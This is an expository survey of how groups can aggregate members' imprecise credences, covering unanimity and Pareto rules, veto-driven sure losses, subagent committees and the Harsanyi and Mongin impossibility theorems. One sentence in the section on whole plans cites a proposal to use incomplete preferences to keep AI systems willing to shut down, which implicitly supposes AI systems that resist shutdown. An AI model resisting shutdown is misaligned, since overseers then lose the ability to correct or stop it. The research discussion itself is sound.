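# Aggregating imprecise credences across several agents: unanimity and Pareto rules and where they fail

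## Sets of probabilities and the choices they support

An agent has imprecise credences when a set of probability functions describes its beliefs better than any single function would. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of rain at "somewhere between 70 and 90 percent" and be unable to defend 80 over 79. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have mostly studied such agents one at a time. Aggregation theory covers how a group, such as a committee or a government, can form joint beliefs from its members' sets of probabilities, and whether its decisions can respect what the members agree on. The usual requirement is unanimity, which economists call the Pareto principle: if every member thinks one option at least as good as another, so must the group. Much of the literature consists of theorems about when a group can satisfy this principle and what it has to give up when it can't.

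### Acts, states and expected utility

The vocabulary comes from the theory of individual choice. A *state* is one way the world might turn out, such as rain tomorrow, described in as much detail as the decision needs. An *act* is an option whose outcome depends on the state, so formally it is a function from states to outcomes. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Doubling all of an agent's utilities, or adding ten to each, changes none of its preferences, so a utility of 5 for one person cannot yet be compared with a utility of 5 for another.

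To get the *expected utility* of an act f under a probability function p, multiply the utility of the outcome in each state by the probability of that state and add up the results:

E_p(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

A ticket worth 10 if it rains and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 3 when the chance of rain is 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the orthodox theory as the rule that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The models below assume that the agent's choice does not affect how likely any state is.

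### Credal sets

All of this requires a probability p, which the evidence does not always supply. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, imagines an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 70 are red or blue in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a black ball is 0.3, but the evidence shows only that the chance of drawing a blue ball is at most 0.7. Some philosophers would let the agent settle on any number from 0 to 0.7. Others find that arbitrary and hold that the agent's credence should be the whole interval.

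On this second view, the agent's beliefs form a *credal set* P, the set of all probability functions that the agent treats as plausible. Each act then has a range of expected utilities rather than a single value. The lowest value over P is the act's *lower expectation* and the highest is its *upper expectation*. A ticket worth 1 if the ball is blue has a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 0.7. For a ticket worth 1 if the ball is black, both are 0.3.

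Someone might hold a credal set because their evidence is sparse or because it conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased. Defenders of precise credences answer that a single number can handle both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the dispute with two coins, one that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and one that has never been tossed. Someone with precise credences will probably give heads a probability of 0.5 for both, which seems to miss a real difference. They can reply that the difference shows up later, because one more toss hardly moves the 0.5 for the tested coin and moves the other a good deal. That is true, but it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin today, since both bets have the same expected utility. Many people do have that preference,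 though anyone who thinks it irrational will find this argument for credal sets weak.

As Lyon explains, the philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished two cases that a set of probabilities might represent. An agent may have a precise credence that it cannot report exactly, or its credence may itself be indeterminate, so that there is no exact number to report. The theorems about groups assume the second case, or at least treat P as everything the agent believes about the states. Aggregating precise credences that people cannot report exactly would be a different problem.

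Most authors take P to be closed, so that the lowest and highest values occur in it, and *convex*, so that it contains every weighted average of its members. With two states, a closed convex credal set is an interval of probabilities that includes its endpoints.

### Preferences that hold under every probability

The most cautious way for an agent with a credal set P to compare two acts is to rank them only when every function in P ranks them the same way. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, call this an *unambiguous preference*. The agent weakly prefers f to g if and only if E_p(f) is at least as high as E_p(g) for every p in P. Much of the literature calls these Bewley preferences, after the economist Truman Bewley, who introduced them. When P contains a single function, they reduce to ordinary expected utility.

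When P contains more than one function, some pairs of acts usually go unranked. One example is the ticket on blue and a sure gain of 0.3. The ticket is worse than the sure gain if the probability of blue is 0.1 and better if it is 0.6. Some functions in P assign the first probability and some the second, so the agent has no unambiguous preference between them.

The agent finds the blue ticket and a sure 0.3 incomparable, which differs from being indifferent between them because a small improvement breaks indifference but does not remove incomparability. The ticket on black has an expected utility of exactly 0.3 under every function in the set, so the agent is indifferent between it and a sure 0.3. If the sure gain rises to 0.31, the agent strictly prefers it to the black ticket. But the agent still cannot rank it against the blue ticket, because the chance of blue runs from 0 to 0.7 and 0.31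 lies inside that range. The agent can rank the two only once the sure gain reaches 0.7. Unlike indifference, incomparability is also not transitive, since the blue ticket is incomparable with both 0.3 and 0.31, though the agent prefers 0.31 to 0.3.

Philosophers apply the same test to careers, works of art and other things that are hard to compare. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test cannot distinguish true incomparability from vagueness in the phrase "better than". That may well be right about careers. In the urn example, the agent's failure to rank follows from the definition of unambiguous preference and the contents of P, so the objection bears on how well the model describes hesitant people and does not affect the arithmetic.

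*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives a short proof of two further facts about unambiguous preference that matter for groups. First, if f does at least as well as g under every probability function in a set, it also does so under every weighted average of those functions, so assuming the set is convex changes none of these preferences. Second, if an agent's credal set shrinks, the agent keeps every ranking it had and may gain new ones. For example, if the range for blue narrowed to between 0.4 and 0.7, the agent would strictly prefer the ticket on blue to a sure 0.3.

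### Four ways to choose

An agent that cannot rank its options still has to choose one. Four rules for choosing with a credal set are common, and a small problem from *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, shows how they differ. The problem has two states, and the probability p of state 1 lies anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

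| Act | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

*Maximality* permits an act unless some single rival has a higher expected utility under every function in the set. Here it permits all three acts. The act f beats h only when p is above 0.4, and g beats h only when p is below 0.6, so neither beats h across the whole range.

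*E-admissibility* permits an act only if it is the best available act under at least one probability function in the set. This rules out h, because f or g has an expected utility of at least 0.5 whatever p is. So h is never best, even though no single alternative has a higher expected utility for every p.

The *maxmin rule* ranks acts by their lowest expected utility. An agent that follows it chooses h, whose lowest expected utility is 0.4, compared with 0.25 for f and g. The *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, ranks acts by a fixed weighted average of their lowest and highest expected utility. With equal weights, f and g tie at 0.5 and h scores 0.4. The agent chooses h only if it is fairly pessimistic, with a weight above 0.7 on the lowest value.

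So a maxmin agent must choose the sure thing, h, while E-admissibility forbids it. The rules disagree less if the agent may toss a fair coin to decide between f and g. That mixture has an expected utility of 0.5 under every p, always higher than that of h, so h is no longer maximal and a maxmin agent rejects it too. Schervish and colleagues build on the statistician Peter Walley's result that maximality and E-admissibility agree when the credal set is closed and the agent can mix its options freely. The two rules also agree whenever there are only two options, as Troffaes (2018) points out in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*.

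With longer menus, the rules can permit different choices. Troffaes considers six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28 and 70 percent. Maximality permits four of them and E-admissibility permits three. The maxmin agent takes the one bet that pays the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, and that bet is again not E-admissible. Every E-admissible act is maximal, and so is every maxmin choice. Hurwicz choices are also maximal, because an act that does better under every probability function has both a higher minimum and a higher maximum expected value.

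Convexity can affect which acts are E-admissible, though it made no difference to unambiguous preference. With its payoff raised to 0.6, h is the best act for any p strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, and so is E-admissible. But if the agent's set contained only 0.25 and 0.75, h would never be best and so would not be E-admissible.

Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) distinguish rules meant to return one option, such as maxmin and Hurwicz, from rules that may return several incomparable ones. The distinction is important for groups because a committee that uses maximality or E-admissibility may be left with a shortlist and no way to choose from it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds the same problem in valuing evidence, which has no single value under either rule until the analyst adds some further way of selecting an act. Maxmin and Hurwicz avoid the problem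 by adding an attitude, caution or optimism, that is not part of the agent's beliefs. Danan and colleagues prove that this is more or less unavoidable. Any complete and transitive ranking that extends an agent's unambiguous preferences and meets a mild continuity condition amounts to weighing each act's lowest expected utility against its highest, though the weight may vary from act to act.

Critics of credal sets argue that they can lead to bad series of choices, as well as leaving single choices unsettled. Adam Elga imagines an agent that knows nothing about a coin's bias and gets two offers in turn. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5. But each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so the agent may decline one after the other and gain nothing, and a maxmin agent that evaluates each offer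 separately will decline both. Elga concluded that credences ought to be precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his critics then found a rule for credal sets that forbids declining both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum, although the rule gives odd advice in other problems. Others see nothing wrong with a rule that merely allows the agent to decline both. The example does show that a rule that is sensible for one choice can work badly over a series of choices.

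### From one agent to a group

A credal set looks a little like a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as a "credal committee" in which each probability function represents one member's beliefs. Unlike the members of most real committees, however, these members all have the same utilities.

The standard model of a group gives each member i a utility function u_i and a credal set P_i. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, use the same set-up as Danan and colleagues. Members may differ in their *tastes* (their utilities over outcomes), their beliefs about the states, or both. The group needs a credal set P_0 and a utility function u_0, which must determine how much each member's gains and losses count. It also needs a way to choose when P_0 leaves its options unranked.

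Danan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a European climate policy. The French government puts the chance that global warming reaches 4°C under the policy at 10 to 50 percent, the British government puts it at 40 to 60 percent, and the European Commission has to evaluate the policy on behalf of both. The percentages are made up, but the disagreement is realistic, since climate scientists themselves work with a range of probabilistic models.

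A second invented decision separates the effects of tastes and beliefs. Suppose that, with the policy in place, the two governments must decide whether to build a joint sea wall. The wall is worth 6 to each of them if warming reaches 4°C and −4 if it does not, and not building is worth 0. At a probability p of severe warming, the wall's expected utility is 10p − 4. Over the British range this runs from 0 to 2, so Britain weakly prefers to build. Over the French range it runs from −3 to 1, so France cannot rank the two options. Since their tastes are identical, this difference comes only from their beliefs. Suppose instead that France has the British beliefs but pays a larger share of the bill, so that the wall is worth −9 to it if warming does not reach 4°C. Its expected utility for France is then 15p − 9, which runs from −3 to 0, so France weakly prefers not to build while Britain still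 weakly prefers to build. When tastes and beliefs both differ, the differences can also cancel out, so that the governments agree on an act for incompatible reasons.

The Commission's choice of P_0 strongly affects what it can decide. In the version where both governments value the wall alike, a probability range of 40 to 50 percent gives the wall an expected utility between 0 and 1, which is enough to justify building. A range of 10 to 60 percent gives an expected utility between −3 and 2, which leaves the Commission without a ranking. These are the ranges to which a stronger and a weaker form of the Pareto principle, respectively, limit its beliefs. The Commission could force a decision by ranking its options with maxmin or Hurwicz, but if the governments also use such rules, differences in taste can make the Pareto principle impossible to satisfy even when their beliefs are identical.

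## Letting the group prefer only what every member prefers

When members disagree about two acts f and g, the Pareto principle lets the group rank either above the other or leave them unranked. The *unanimity rule* removes that freedom by having the group weakly prefer f to g if and only if every member does. A committee that compares options by majority vote can satisfy the Pareto principle, since a unanimous opinion always has a majority, but to follow the unanimity rule it would have to give every member a veto.

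The unanimity rule gives the group exactly the preferences that the Pareto principle requires, though the principle allows the group to have others. The group can apply the rule without weighing one member's gains against another's losses, which explains much of its appeal.

### What a unanimous group believes

Suppose first that the members have the same tastes. All of them then weakly prefer f to g exactly when E_p(f) is at least E_p(g) for every p in any of their credal sets, and so for every weighted average of those functions too. The group therefore has the unambiguous preferences of a single agent whose credal set is the *convex hull* of the members' sets, meaning all the weighted averages of the functions found in them:

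P_0 = conv(P_1 ∪ P_2 ∪ … ∪ P_n).

For France (10 to 50 percent) and Britain (40 to 60 percent), the hull runs from 10 to 60 percent. Danan and colleagues note that the economists Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong essentially use this kind of hull in their "belief neutral" criterion for judging social welfare when each individual has precise beliefs.

A hull can contain probabilities that no member finds plausible. If the French range were 10 to 30 percent, the hull would still include 35. As with a single agent, these extra probabilities don't change the ranking of any two acts, but they can affect a choice from a longer menu. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and Ann thinks the probability of heads (H) is 0.3 while Ben thinks it is 0.7. They care only about their joint winnings, and each extra unit of money is worth the same to both. They can take a bet that pays 100 on H, a bet that pays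 100 on tails, or a sure 60. Neither would pick the sure 60, since each expects 70 from one of the bets. But the sure 60 is the best option at a probability of 0.5, so a group that applies E-admissibility to the whole hull may choose it as a compromise.

In *Pareto unanimity and consensus*, Levi (1997) discusses the view of Teddy Seidenfeld, Jay Kadane and Mark Schervish that a consensus should preserve every comparison on which the parties agree. If two people share a utility function but differ in their probabilities, each probability function the consensus permits must then be a weighted average of theirs. Levi accepts these averages. The set of all such averages is convex, as he already required of an individual's credences. The same reasoning applies to utilities when the two people share a probability function.

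Suppose now that Ann and Ben differ in tastes as well as beliefs. Ann values only wine and Ben values only cheese, with each prize worth 1 to the person who likes it. Act f delivers cheese on heads and wine on tails, and act g does the reverse. Ann and Ben each give f an expected utility of 0.7 and g an expected utility of 0.3, so the unanimity rule ranks f above g. To reproduce that ranking, the group has to keep each member's beliefs together with that member's tastes, because someone with Ann's beliefs and Ben's tastes would value f at 0.3 and g at 0.7. The group therefore needs a set of probability-utility pairs, each combining a member's utility function with one probability function from that member's credal set. It weakly prefers one act to another when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every pair.

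The average of two such pairs may not itself be a probability-utility pair. Half of Ann's valuation plus half of Ben's makes cheese worth 0.35 and wine 0.15 on heads, and the reverse on tails. This valuation favours cheese on heads and wine on tails, so no single probability function with fixed tastes can produce it. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, shows that this is a general feature of incomplete preferences. He takes a standard list of axioms for expected utility and drops the requirement that the agent rank every pair of acts. The remaining axioms yield a convex set of expected utilities in which tastes may vary with the state, and at least one of them must be an ordinary probability-utility pair. To get a set made up only of such pairs, Nau has to strengthen the axiom that keeps tastes the same in every state.

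### The case for an undecided group

A group with a set of probabilities, or of pairs, will often have to act without a ranking. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, argues that this need not make it irrational. He thinks that families, firms and governments can be agents, and that the same standards of rational choice apply to all agents, whether people, automata or institutions. People often have to choose before they have settled how to weigh what matters to them. Levi uses Sartre's example of a son torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If the son joins, he need not think that joining was best all things considered. Levi concludes that a group may also choose while its conflict remains unresolved.

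The economist James Buchanan objected that a group's preferences cannot coherently depend on its members' values. He thought that if the group is an agent, its choices can be judged only by its own values. Levi replies that people sometimes try to promote the welfare of others, and that an institution could do the same without contradiction.

Levi also finds support in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. According to the theorem, no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete group ranking while meeting a few conditions, including the Pareto principle and the absence of a dictator. Levi argues that Arrow's conditions exclude every way of resolving the conflict between the members, and that the contradiction appears only because Arrow still requires a resolution.

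When expected utility doesn't settle a choice, Levi lets the agent use a secondary test, such as comparing worst cases. He illustrates this with a problem from the economist Maurice Allais. An urn holds 1 red, 89 white and 10 blue balls. In the first choice, option A pays $1 million whatever the color, while B pays nothing on red, $1 million on white and $5 million on blue. In the second, C pays $1 million on red or blue, and D pays $5 million on blue only. Many people choose A and then D, but no single utility function for money can make both choices best, because A has higher expected utility than B exactly when C has higher expected utility than D. Both comparisons depend on whether going from nothing to $1 million adds more than ten times as much utility as going from $1 million to $5 million.

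Levi's example is about one person who can't decide on that ratio, but it applies equally well to a committee. If one member puts the ratio at 8 and another at 12, the unanimity rule doesn't rank A against B or C against D. The committee can then choose A over B because A's worst case is better. C and D have the same worst case, so it can choose D because D's second-worst outcome is better. These choices don't show that the committee prefers A to B or D to C, so they violate no principle about preferences.

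Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish start from the Pareto principle. When members differ in both beliefs and tastes, one probability function and one utility function usually cannot preserve all the shared comparisons, so a group that insists on preserving them has to leave some options unranked. For such cases, Levi proposed pairing every permissible probability function with every permissible utility function. In the wine and cheese example, that would give up the shared preference for f, because it adds an imaginary member with Ann's beliefs and Ben's tastes.

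Levi makes a good case that an undecided group can be rational. His case gives weaker support to a rule that leaves a group undecided whenever a single member dissents. Levi himself objects to conditions that prevent a society from resolving any conflict at all. He allows comparisons between people's interests and, in some problems, even lets a few members decide.

### More members, fewer rankings

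Under the unanimity rule, a new member can remove the group's weak preferences but never add one. In the sea-wall example with shared tastes, Britain on its own weakly prefers to build. When France joins, the two options become unranked, and no third government can restore the ranking, however good its evidence. In terms of credal sets, a new member can widen the hull but never narrow it. A government that puts the chance of severe warming at 20 to 55 percent changes nothing, because the hull already covers that range. If a government puts it anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, the group can rank two acts only when one is at least as good as the other in every state.

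Strict preferences are a small exception. If all the members are indifferent between f and g and a newcomer strictly prefers f, the group comes to strictly prefer f too, because it loses its weak preference for g over f.

Under the unanimity rule, a new member's evidence can affect the group's preferences only by giving that member grounds to veto one. The group can therefore become less able to decide as informed people join it, which seems odd, since one would often expect their evidence to help.

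### Sure gains that the group refuses

Ann and Ben again have the same tastes and give H probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Someone offers the group a bet that pays 60 on H and loses 50 on tails, and later offers a second bet that loses 50 on H and pays 60 on tails.

| Offer | If H | If tails | Expected value for Ann | Expected value for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet one | +60 | −50 | −17 | +27 |
| Bet two | −50 | +60 | +27 | −17 |
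| Both bets | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Ann vetoes bet one and Ben vetoes bet two, so the group gives up a certain profit of 10.

This applies Elga's argument to a group instead of a single agent. Ann and Ben each have the precise credences that Elga recommends, and neither would turn down both bets if acting alone. The problem comes from how they combine their opinions. To follow Elga's advice, the group would need a single probability for H. It would then accept at least one bet, because bet one is worth taking when that probability is above about 0.45 and bet two when it is below about 0.55. But the members would first have to agree on the probability, and if they could do that, they would have little need for vetoes.

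### Vetoes and the status quo

An undecided group can also lose what it already has. Suppose that Ann and Ben hold a sure 50 and accept any swap that they do not both oppose. They can exchange the 50 for a bet that pays 100 if H is true. The bet is worth 30 to Ann and 70 to Ben, so Ben favors the swap and it goes through. They can then exchange the bet for a sure 45, which Ann favors, so that swap goes through too. They end up with 45, although both prefer 50.

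The obvious protection is to keep the status quo unless every member gains from a change. The group then stays at 50. It can never swap its way back to an option it gave up, because every member gains from each swap by their own estimate. But the result depends on the starting point. If the group starts with the bet on H, it refuses both the sure 50 and the sure 45. If it starts with 45, it refuses the bet but accepts 50.

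Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, treats this dependence as a useful feature. He describes an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, likes a pizza with both toppings best, and won't trade one single topping for the other. No utility function describes this agent, but nobody can exploit it. It behaves like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must approve any change. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycle. He also argues that markets work this way, because traders never agree to redistribute wealth among themselves, which makes the market's behavior depend on its history.

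One commenter asked what the agent does if it has neither topping and must pick one. The reply was that its preferences don't settle this, so the answer depends on how the committee works internally. That seems right, but it limits how much a status-quo rule can help real groups, which often face choices where no option counts as doing nothing. Wentworth also left uncertainty aside. He conjectured that a committee of expected-utility maximizers could represent uncertain agents too, and called the problem wide open. Nau's result covers part of it, for preferences that do not depend on history, and suggests that some committee members might need tastes that vary with the state.

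### Can the members trade their vetoes?

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that members with vetoes can do better by signing a contract that completes the group's ranking. In their example, John and David share a pizza. John gives anchovy, mushroom and pepperoni utilities of 1, 2 and 3, while David gives them 3, 1 and 2. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom if they can't switch directly to pepperoni.

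A made-up example shows how a contract helps. Suppose John and David will start with anchovy with probability 3/4 and mushroom with probability 1/4. They then get one offer, which is pepperoni if they hold anchovy and anchovy if they hold mushroom. With both vetoes in place, John expects 1.25 and David expects 2.5. If both gave up their vetoes completely, David would expect only 2.25, so he would not sign. Suppose instead that John gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/3, decided by a random draw. They still end with anchovy with probability 3/4, but the other 1/4 is now pepperoni instead of mushroom. John then expects 1.5 and David 2.75.

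Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such preferences are unstable. Whenever the group prefers B to A and cannot rank C against either, its members have a reason to sign a contract of this kind, and this continues until the group behaves like a single utility maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and acknowledge that it assumes John and David have the same beliefs about which offers will come. If their beliefs differ, there may be no contract that suits both, though bets or insurance between them might help.

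Sharing the same beliefs is not enough either when members have credal sets. Suppose John and David both put the chance of starting with anchovy anywhere from 1/2 to 5/6, and each signs a contract only if he expects to gain under every probability in that range. John gains 2 from a move to pepperoni and loses 1 from a move to anchovy, and David the reverse. If the chance of anchovy is 1/2, John gains only if David is more than 0.5 times as likely as John to give up his veto. If it is 5/6, David gains only if he is less than 0.4 times as likely as John to do so. No contract of this kind satisfies both conditions. The argument for completing the group's ranking is therefore much weaker when the members' beliefs are imprecise.

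### Choosing whole plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) disputes the claim that incomplete preferences lead to avoidable losses. The question had some practical interest because Elliott Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to keep AI systems willing to shut down. Petersen's agent compares whole plans for a series of choices. At each step it picks any plan that is still acceptable, unless another still-acceptable plan strictly dominated it at an earlier step. Petersen proves that this agent is never forced into a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. The proofs cover an agent that keeps reconsidering its plans and one that reasons backward from its own later choices. Under uncertainty, the result for the reconsidering agent holds only if the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Petersen gives no formal proof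 for an agent that sticks to its first plan, because such an agent by definition never carries out a plan that was worse from an earlier standpoint.

The rule stops the swaps from 50 to 45 if the group remembers what it has given up. Once Ann and Ben have exchanged the 50 for the bet, they may not exchange the bet for 45, because they could have kept 50. But they may keep the bet, so the outcome now depends on their past choices.

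The rule works less well for the two bets. It excludes refusing both, which is worse than accepting both, but it still permits accepting only bet two, which Ann values at 27, compared with 10 for both. If Ann blocks bet one, the rule then requires the group to take bet two. Ben can't veto it, even though he expects to lose 17 and would have preferred to refuse both bets. Ben can object to this result, whereas a single person with mixed feelings has no separate member who could. The group would need a further agreement to accept both bets. The members also have to know that a second bet is coming. And although Petersen's framework allows for imprecise beliefs, the proofs assume precise ones, so they do not cover a group whose members disagree about probabilities.

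Petersen also considers whether an agent that follows the rule ends up acting as if its preferences were complete, which he calls trammelling. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water and sets off toward one of them. An observer can soon predict where the mule will end up, but that doesn't show the mule has a preference, because both plans were permissible at the start. For agents that do not foresee all their options, he proves that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far any such completion can go. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent settles everything when it picks its first plan. The objection has some force for a committee, because its members can avoid ranking every option in general but still have to agree on one plan, and they can't determine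 which one by vetoes alone.

### Finding the undominated acts and completing the ranking

Danan and colleagues call an act optimal if the group strictly prefers no other available act to it, so the optimal acts are the ones the group's ranking leaves open. They show how to find these acts when the group has one utility function and a credal set P_0, a case that includes the unanimity rule with shared tastes. Any available act that has the highest expected utility under a probability function in the interior of P_0 is optimal. If the group can mix its options freely, every optimal act has the highest expected utility under some function in P_0. And if a finite list of linear constraints describes the available acts, functions in the interior are enough to find every optimal act.

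Ann and Ben's hull runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose they can divide a stake in any proportion between a bet that pays 100 on H and one that pays 100 on tails. At a probability of 0.5, every division is worth 50, so one calculation shows that every division is optimal. At the edge of the hull, however, an option can tie for best even though the group strictly prefers another. If the only options are a sure 30 and the bet on H, both are worth 30 at a probability of 0.3. But the bet is worth more at every other probability in the hull, so the group strictly prefers it.

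To choose among the optimal acts, the group can *complete* its ranking. For Danan and colleagues, a completion ranks every pair of acts, keeps all of the group's weak preferences and keeps its strict preferences among sure outcomes. It therefore respects everything on which Ann and Ben unambiguously agree. Their result about weighing lowest against highest expected utilities applies here too, so any transitive completion that meets the mild continuity condition gives each act f the value

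V(f) = α(f) × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α(f)) × (highest expected utility),

where α(f), a number from 0 to 1, is the caution with which the group treats f.

Adopting a single probability also fits this formula. If the group settles on 0.4 for H, bet one is worth −6 and bet two is worth 16. Both bets range from −17 to 27 over the hull, so the group applies a caution of 0.75 to bet one and 0.25 to bet two. But some choices of α rank bets incorrectly. A bet that pays 100 on H is better than one that pays 95 on H, but a group that used full caution for the first and none for the second would value them at 30 and 66.5, reversing the order. A fixed α, as in the Hurwicz rule, never causes such a reversal.

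A complete and transitive ranking stops the group from swapping 50 for the bet and then the bet for 45. Refusing sure gains is harder to rule out. If the group uses the same caution for every act and values the two bets one at a time, it accepts both when its caution is below about 0.61 and refuses both when it is higher.

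## Why precise believers who differ in beliefs and tastes cannot be merged

A group could avoid vetoes and gaps in its ranking by maximizing expected utility, using one probability function and one utility function that combine those of its members. Suppose all the members have precise beliefs. If they also have the same tastes, the group can adopt any weighted average of their probabilities and still satisfy the Pareto principle. If they share beliefs but differ in tastes, it can add up their utilities. But if they differ in both, it can usually satisfy the principle only by adopting one member's probabilities and utilities.

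### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved the result for shared beliefs in 1955. The members of his group rank lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts, such as a 30 percent chance of one outcome and a 70 percent chance of another. Each member ranks them by expected utility, and so does the group. Harsanyi added only *Pareto indifference*, which requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

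u_0 = a_1 × u_1 + a_2 × u_2 + … + a_n × u_n + b.

If each member assigns two lotteries the same expected utility, every member is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The value of a lottery to the group therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two lotteries gives an expected utility halfway between theirs, for each member and for the group, so this dependence must be linear.

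Pareto indifference alone permits negative weights, which would count a member's gains as losses. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* lists conditions that avoid this. If the group also respects unanimous weak preferences, it can use weights of zero or more. If it satisfies the *strong Pareto principle*, it can make every weight positive. This principle combines Pareto indifference with the requirement that the group strictly prefer f to g whenever at least one member does and no member prefers g to f. None of these conditions fixes the size of the weights, so the group still has to decide how much each member's interests count.

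Harsanyi thought that rational people with the same information would hold the same beliefs, which would make his assumption of shared probabilities less restrictive. In *Agents in Discord*, Metschl replies that groups often have to decide before their members have enough information to agree.

### When beliefs differ too

Metschl adapts an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Alice and Bob have to choose between x and y, whose outcomes depend on which of two states is true.

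| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of x in states 1 and 2 | Utility of y in states 1 and 2 | Expected utility of x | Expected utility of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.2 | 10 and 3 | 1 and 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 2 and 9 | 9 and 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 0.45 | 6 and 6 | 5 and 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, but a group that averages their probabilities and utilities prefers x.

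Changing the weights does not help in general, as the wine and cheese example from the previous section shows. Ann values only wine and gives heads a probability of 0.3, while Ben values only cheese and gives heads a probability of 0.7. Suppose they also have a random device and agree on its odds. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group must then assign some value a to wine and some value b to cheese.

Ann is indifferent between wine on heads and a 30 percent chance of wine from the device, and so is Ben, who gets no cheese either way. The group must therefore be indifferent too, so a × p(heads) = 0.3 × a. Likewise, comparing cheese on heads with a 70 percent chance of cheese gives b × p(heads) = 0.7 × b. If a and b are both above zero, the group has to put heads at both 0.3 and 0.7, which is impossible. If b is zero, the group values only wine and puts heads at 0.3, exactly like Ann. If a is zero,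 the group values only cheese and puts heads at 0.7, exactly like Ben.

### Three versions of the theorem

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied general procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. If all the members hold the same beliefs, the group must adopt them. The group also may not choose an act when every member thinks another available act is better (Pareto optimality). They proved that under these conditions one member must dictate the group's beliefs.

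In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Jay Kadane and Mark Schervish dropped the requirement of separate aggregation and asked whether two people could reach, by any method, a compromise that was itself an expected-utility ranking. They used Anscombe and Aumann's framework, in which the outcome of an act in each state can be a lottery with known odds, like those of Ann and Ben's device. They also used the *weak Pareto principle*, under which the group must strictly prefer f to g if both members do. If the members have different beliefs, and their tastes are neither the same nor exactly opposed, the only expected-utility rankings that satisfy this principle are the two members' own.

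Philippe Mongin extended the result in 1995 to groups of any size and to Leonard Savage's framework, which has no lotteries with known odds. Savage derives all probabilities from preferences and assumes instead that events can be divided into ever less likely ones. Mongin found that the conclusion depends on which version of the Pareto principle the group adopts and how its members' beliefs and tastes differ. Under the weak principle, if no member's probability function is a combination of the others', one member dictates the group's utilities. If no member's utility function is a combination of the others', one member dictates the group's probabilities. If both conditions hold, a single member dictates both the group's utilities and its probabilities.

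Under the strong Pareto principle, even a dictatorship cannot satisfy the requirements. If Ann is the dictator, the group has her preferences, so it is indifferent between cheese and nothing. But Ben strictly prefers cheese to nothing and Ann is indifferent, so the strong principle requires the group to prefer cheese.

The conditions on diversity matter in larger groups, where members can disagree about both beliefs and tastes without causing an impossibility. Suppose Carl joins with Ann's beliefs and Ben's tastes, and Dora joins with Ben's beliefs and Ann's tastes. The group can now assign heads a probability of 0.5 and value wine and cheese equally. Its expected utility for any act is then half the sum of the four members' expected utilities, so it satisfies even the strong Pareto principle. In the original pair, the person who likes wine also thinks tails more likely, and no one has the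 other combinations of beliefs and tastes to balance this.

### The duel

The best-known objection to the Pareto principle in these theorems comes from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. At exactly 85 percent, each expects

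0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

from fighting, which is better than the 0 he gets from staying at home. The Pareto principle therefore requires society to prefer the duel. But whoever wins, the utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4.

That total assumes that a unit of utility counts the same for both men. Someone might reject this assumption, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The first man gains from the duel only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and the second gains only if the first man's chance is below 1/6. No probability satisfies both conditions, so if the two men agreed on the probability, at least one would refuse to fight.

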